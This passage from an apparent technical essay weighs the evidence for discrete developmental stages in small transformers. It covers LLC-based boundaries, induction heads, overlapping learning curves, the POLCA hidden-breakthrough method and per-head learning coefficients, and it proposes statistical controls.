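An attention head depends on four matrices, so the last row is a rough guide to how a head might form. In that row, the quiet period is 27 times as long as the period of fast change. If a long enough quiet period makes a stage real, this model can produce real stages. The critics' explanation therefore doesn't rule out stages, and whether they appear depends on how much the different abilities overlap.

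Abilities can also depend on one another. An induction head needs a previous-token head, which needs information about position. Let a be the strength of a first ability and b the strength of a second one that can grow only as fast as the first allows:

da/dt = a(1 − a) and db/dt = ab(1 − b).

Suppose a measured quantity rises equally with a and b. If b is at 0.1% of its full strength before the first ability develops, the quantity's slope falls to 24% of its peak between the two rises. If b starts at 1%, the slope falls only to 63%, and if b starts at 10%, the slope doesn't dip between the rises. The dependence between a and b is the same in all three cases, but a plateau finder that looks for slopes below 30% of the peak would draw a boundary only in the first.

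The two explanations make different predictions about the parts of a network. If the whole network settles near one solution and then moves to another, parts with unrelated jobs should pause together at a boundary. If training consists of overlapping learning curves, each part should change on its own schedule, and many parts should keep changing through a boundary. Larger networks should also show fewer clear pauses, because they learn more things and some of that learning will happen during what would otherwise be pauses.

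The multi-component explanation also has weaknesses. It too explains the language model's stages after the fact, because it relies on a list of abilities that Hoogland and colleagues had already identified. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the LLC can detect a change without anyone knowing in advance which mechanism to look for. Rising S-curves also can't explain why the LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4.

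### How closely the measurements match the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then looked for changes that would give the stages meaning. Because the stages cover the whole training run, every change falls inside one of them, so a change supports a boundary only if it starts, stops or reverses near that boundary.

| Boundary | Change near the boundary | Change that crosses it or comes early |
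|---|---|---|
| LM1 to LM2, step 900 | predictions are closest to bigrams; positions start to matter | none reported |
| LM2 to LM3, step 6,500 | two heads attend more to the previous token | some first-layer heads had begun to do so in LM2 |
| LM3 to LM4, step 8,500 | induction heads start to form | attention to the previous token keeps rising |
| LM4 to LM5, step 17,000 | no significant change found afterwards | none reported |
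| LR1 to LR2, step 1,000 | average squared prediction reaches its minimum slightly later | none reported |
| LR2 to LR3, step 40,000 | performance on large inputs starts to worsen | embeddings had begun to collapse near the end of LR2 |
| LR3 to LR4, step 126,000 | the loss of normalisation weights spreads to earlier layers | weights in the final layer shrink on both sides |
| LR4 to LR5, step 320,000 | no significant change found afterwards | none reported |

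The first boundary in each network has the best support, because a separate measurement reverses there. The reversal is useful evidence because both boundaries are near-plateaus, which two overlapping smooth rises could also produce.

The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are harder to defend because the induction circuit formed across both of them, over three stages. The heads that later made up the circuit began to compose during LM2, meaning that one head's output started to reach the part of the network's internal state that another head reads. Hoogland and colleagues note that this happened before any measurable change in the network's outputs or attention patterns. The previous-token heads then developed through LM3 and LM4.

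### How easily a boundary finds an event

If enough measurements are checked, at least one will probably have a noticeable feature near any given boundary by chance. Suppose each measurement has one such feature, placed at random in log time over the 2.7 decades that the language model's checkpoints span. The feature has a 7% chance of falling within 0.1 decades of a given boundary, which is within about 20 to 25% of the boundary's step number. With nine unrelated measurements, the chance that at least one feature falls that close is 50%.

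Finding an event inside a stage is even easier, provided the stage is long. With 20 such measurements, the chance that at least one feature falls in LM5 is 98%, compared with 59% for the much shorter LM3.

The actual search was less arbitrary than this. Earlier research had singled out bigrams and induction heads, and these don't develop at random times. The search could also fail, as it did in LM5 and LR5. Even so, when researchers have tried many measurements, finding one that matches a boundary is weak evidence for that boundary.

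The remedy is to fix the boundaries before looking at the measurements. A researcher would choose the smoothing, the tolerance and the time axis, then list the measurements, with a rule for dating each one. For example, a previous-token head might count as starting to form when its score has completed 10% of its total rise. The researcher would also state how close a date must be to a boundary to count as a match, then apply these choices to new runs.

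With several runs, the researcher can also match each run's LLC boundaries with measurements from the same run, and then with measurements from the others. If a boundary marks the event, the dates should agree better within a run than between runs. Boundaries and measurements from five runs can be paired in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.8%. If some runs learn everything faster, that alone would make the dates agree better within a run, so she would first need to adjust for each run's overall speed.

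A more convincing experiment would be to change the architecture or the training data so that induction heads form later, and check whether the boundary at step 8,500 moves with them while the one at step 900 stays put. Hoogland and colleagues say that future work should look for a causal link of this kind.

### Sudden learning inside a smooth total

Overlapping curves can hide abrupt changes as well as create false boundaries. Suppose a network learns its kth skill in a single jump at step k², lowering the loss by an amount proportional to 1/k². The remaining loss after t steps is then roughly proportional to 1/√t, the same power law that change-point methods cut into false stages. The tenth skill removes about 10% of the remaining loss and the hundredth about 1%. With 1% noise, the later jumps would be invisible in the total loss, even though the network learned every skill abruptly.

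Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) solved a more realistic model of this type in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. The model treats each skill as a separate function. They derived formulas for the emergence of individual skills and for the scaling laws that relate total loss to training time, data and model size.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* looks for such skills in real networks without naming them in advance. Its method, POLCA, separates the loss in two ways, by example and by direction in parameter space. At regular checkpoints, it picks the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, at right angles to the directions it already has. Between two checkpoints, the change in an example's loss due to movement along one direction is approximately

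(slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance the network moved along it),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example and direction. A clustering algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but it didn't isolate the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column, since at most 51% of the examples in any cluster involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the examples in the best cluster involved a carry, and that cluster contained 74% of the carry examples that the algorithm had assigned to any cluster.

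They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. For instance, one cluster contained cases where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The evidence that the network learned these skills suddenly is weaker. In the addition task, the total loss levelled off at about step 1,000. The study counts a cluster as having a hidden breakthrough if its average break comes after that step. By this measure, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had one, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. But the study dates each break at the step with the largest increase in slope, and this rule returns a step for any curve, even a smooth one. For a falling loss, the formula as printed picks the step where the drop levels off, although the paper describes that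 step as the start of a breakthrough.

An example's loss along some direction might fall on a smooth logistic curve centred at step 3,000, taking 2,600 steps to go from 10% to 90% of the fall. The rule puts the break at about step 3,800, so this would count as a hidden breakthrough even though the fall takes a quarter of the run. The count measures how late a change comes, so a researcher would need to measure separately how long the change takes.

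The study does include controls for the choice of directions. Only 3.1% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs with random directions, compared with 30.4% when the method calculated its directions from checkpoints in shuffled order. The late breaks therefore depend heavily on using steeply curved directions. The grouping of examples is more robust, since even random directions produced a cluster with 90% carry examples.

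None of these controls is a null model of smooth change. A researcher could build one by replacing each example's curve with a smooth curve of the same height and midpoint, then repeat the clustering and count the breakthroughs again.

### The timetables of individual attention heads

If the multi-component explanation is right, different parts of a network should change at different times. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate LLC for each of the 16 attention heads in the same type of two-layer language model. To estimate a head's LLC, their sampler changes only that head's weights.

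The heads' curves look similar at first and then diverge. Heads with the same function have curves of similar height and shape, with turning points in similar places. These similarities were enough for automatic clustering to reproduce the researchers' classification of the heads by function. The curves differ between groups, and Wang and colleagues describe the heads' development as staggered. Even the two induction heads acquired in-context learning at different times.

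The turning points therefore coincide within groups of heads but not across the whole network. This fits components whose learning overlaps better than a network that settles and moves as a whole, although the components seem to be groups of heads rather than individual heads.

The heads' curves can't show exactly where the whole network's boundaries should fall, because the network's LLC isn't the sum of the heads' LLCs. Varying one head at a time misses changes in the loss that depend on several heads at once. A researcher could still count how many heads have a turning point within 0.1 decades of each stage boundary, and compare that with the count near randomly chosen steps.

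Wang and colleagues also found changes during LM5, where the earlier search had found nothing significant. They estimated the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can produce only fairly simple token patterns. Relative to estimates on ordinary text, these began to fall in LM3 for a group of first-layer heads but rose for similar heads in the second layer. In LM5, the second-layer estimates began to fall too.

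Their explanation is that the first-layer heads gave up some simple patterns and began to support the second layer in harder tasks, such as matching nested brackets. To test this, they disrupted the signals from these heads to a second-layer head that matches brackets. This raised the network's loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the point in training when they expected the heads to change roles.

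LM5 had looked empty because nobody had yet measured what changed during it. But if better measurements can find a change in a stage that seemed empty, they could probably also find one in a randomly chosen stretch of training.

### Stages without sharp edges

On a middle view, stages are a useful summary of a run even though they have no exact beginning or end. Järviniemi compares a network's development with human growth and mentions puberty. Puberty is a real stage with its own causes, but nobody can name the day it starts, and different parts of the body change on different schedules. A doctor could choose a date, but it would depend on which change she measured.

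Hoogland and colleagues have moved partly towards this position. In 2024, they described the stages as discrete. The 2025 journal version refers to "approximate developmental stages" and concludes that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. It also says that the divisions are specific to these training runs, although other seeds give similar ones. But it still calls the stages distinct and gives each boundary as a single step.

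Where one stage gradually gives way to the next, a range of training steps would describe the boundary more accurately than a single step. A researcher could report when each ability reached 10% and 90% of its final strength and show where these intervals overlap. The induction circuit would then appear as one long development starting in LM2, rather than being split across three stages.

Researchers can also test whether stages are a useful summary. Describing a measurement by its average in each of five stages takes nine numbers: four boundaries and five averages. A smooth polynomial in log time with nine coefficients is equally complex. A researcher could fit both to some of the runs, taking the stage boundaries from the LLC, and see which better predicts the same measurement in the other runs. Flat averages would be at a disadvantage if abilities rise gradually within a stage, so she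 should also compare sloping segments with a smooth curve that has the same number of parameters.
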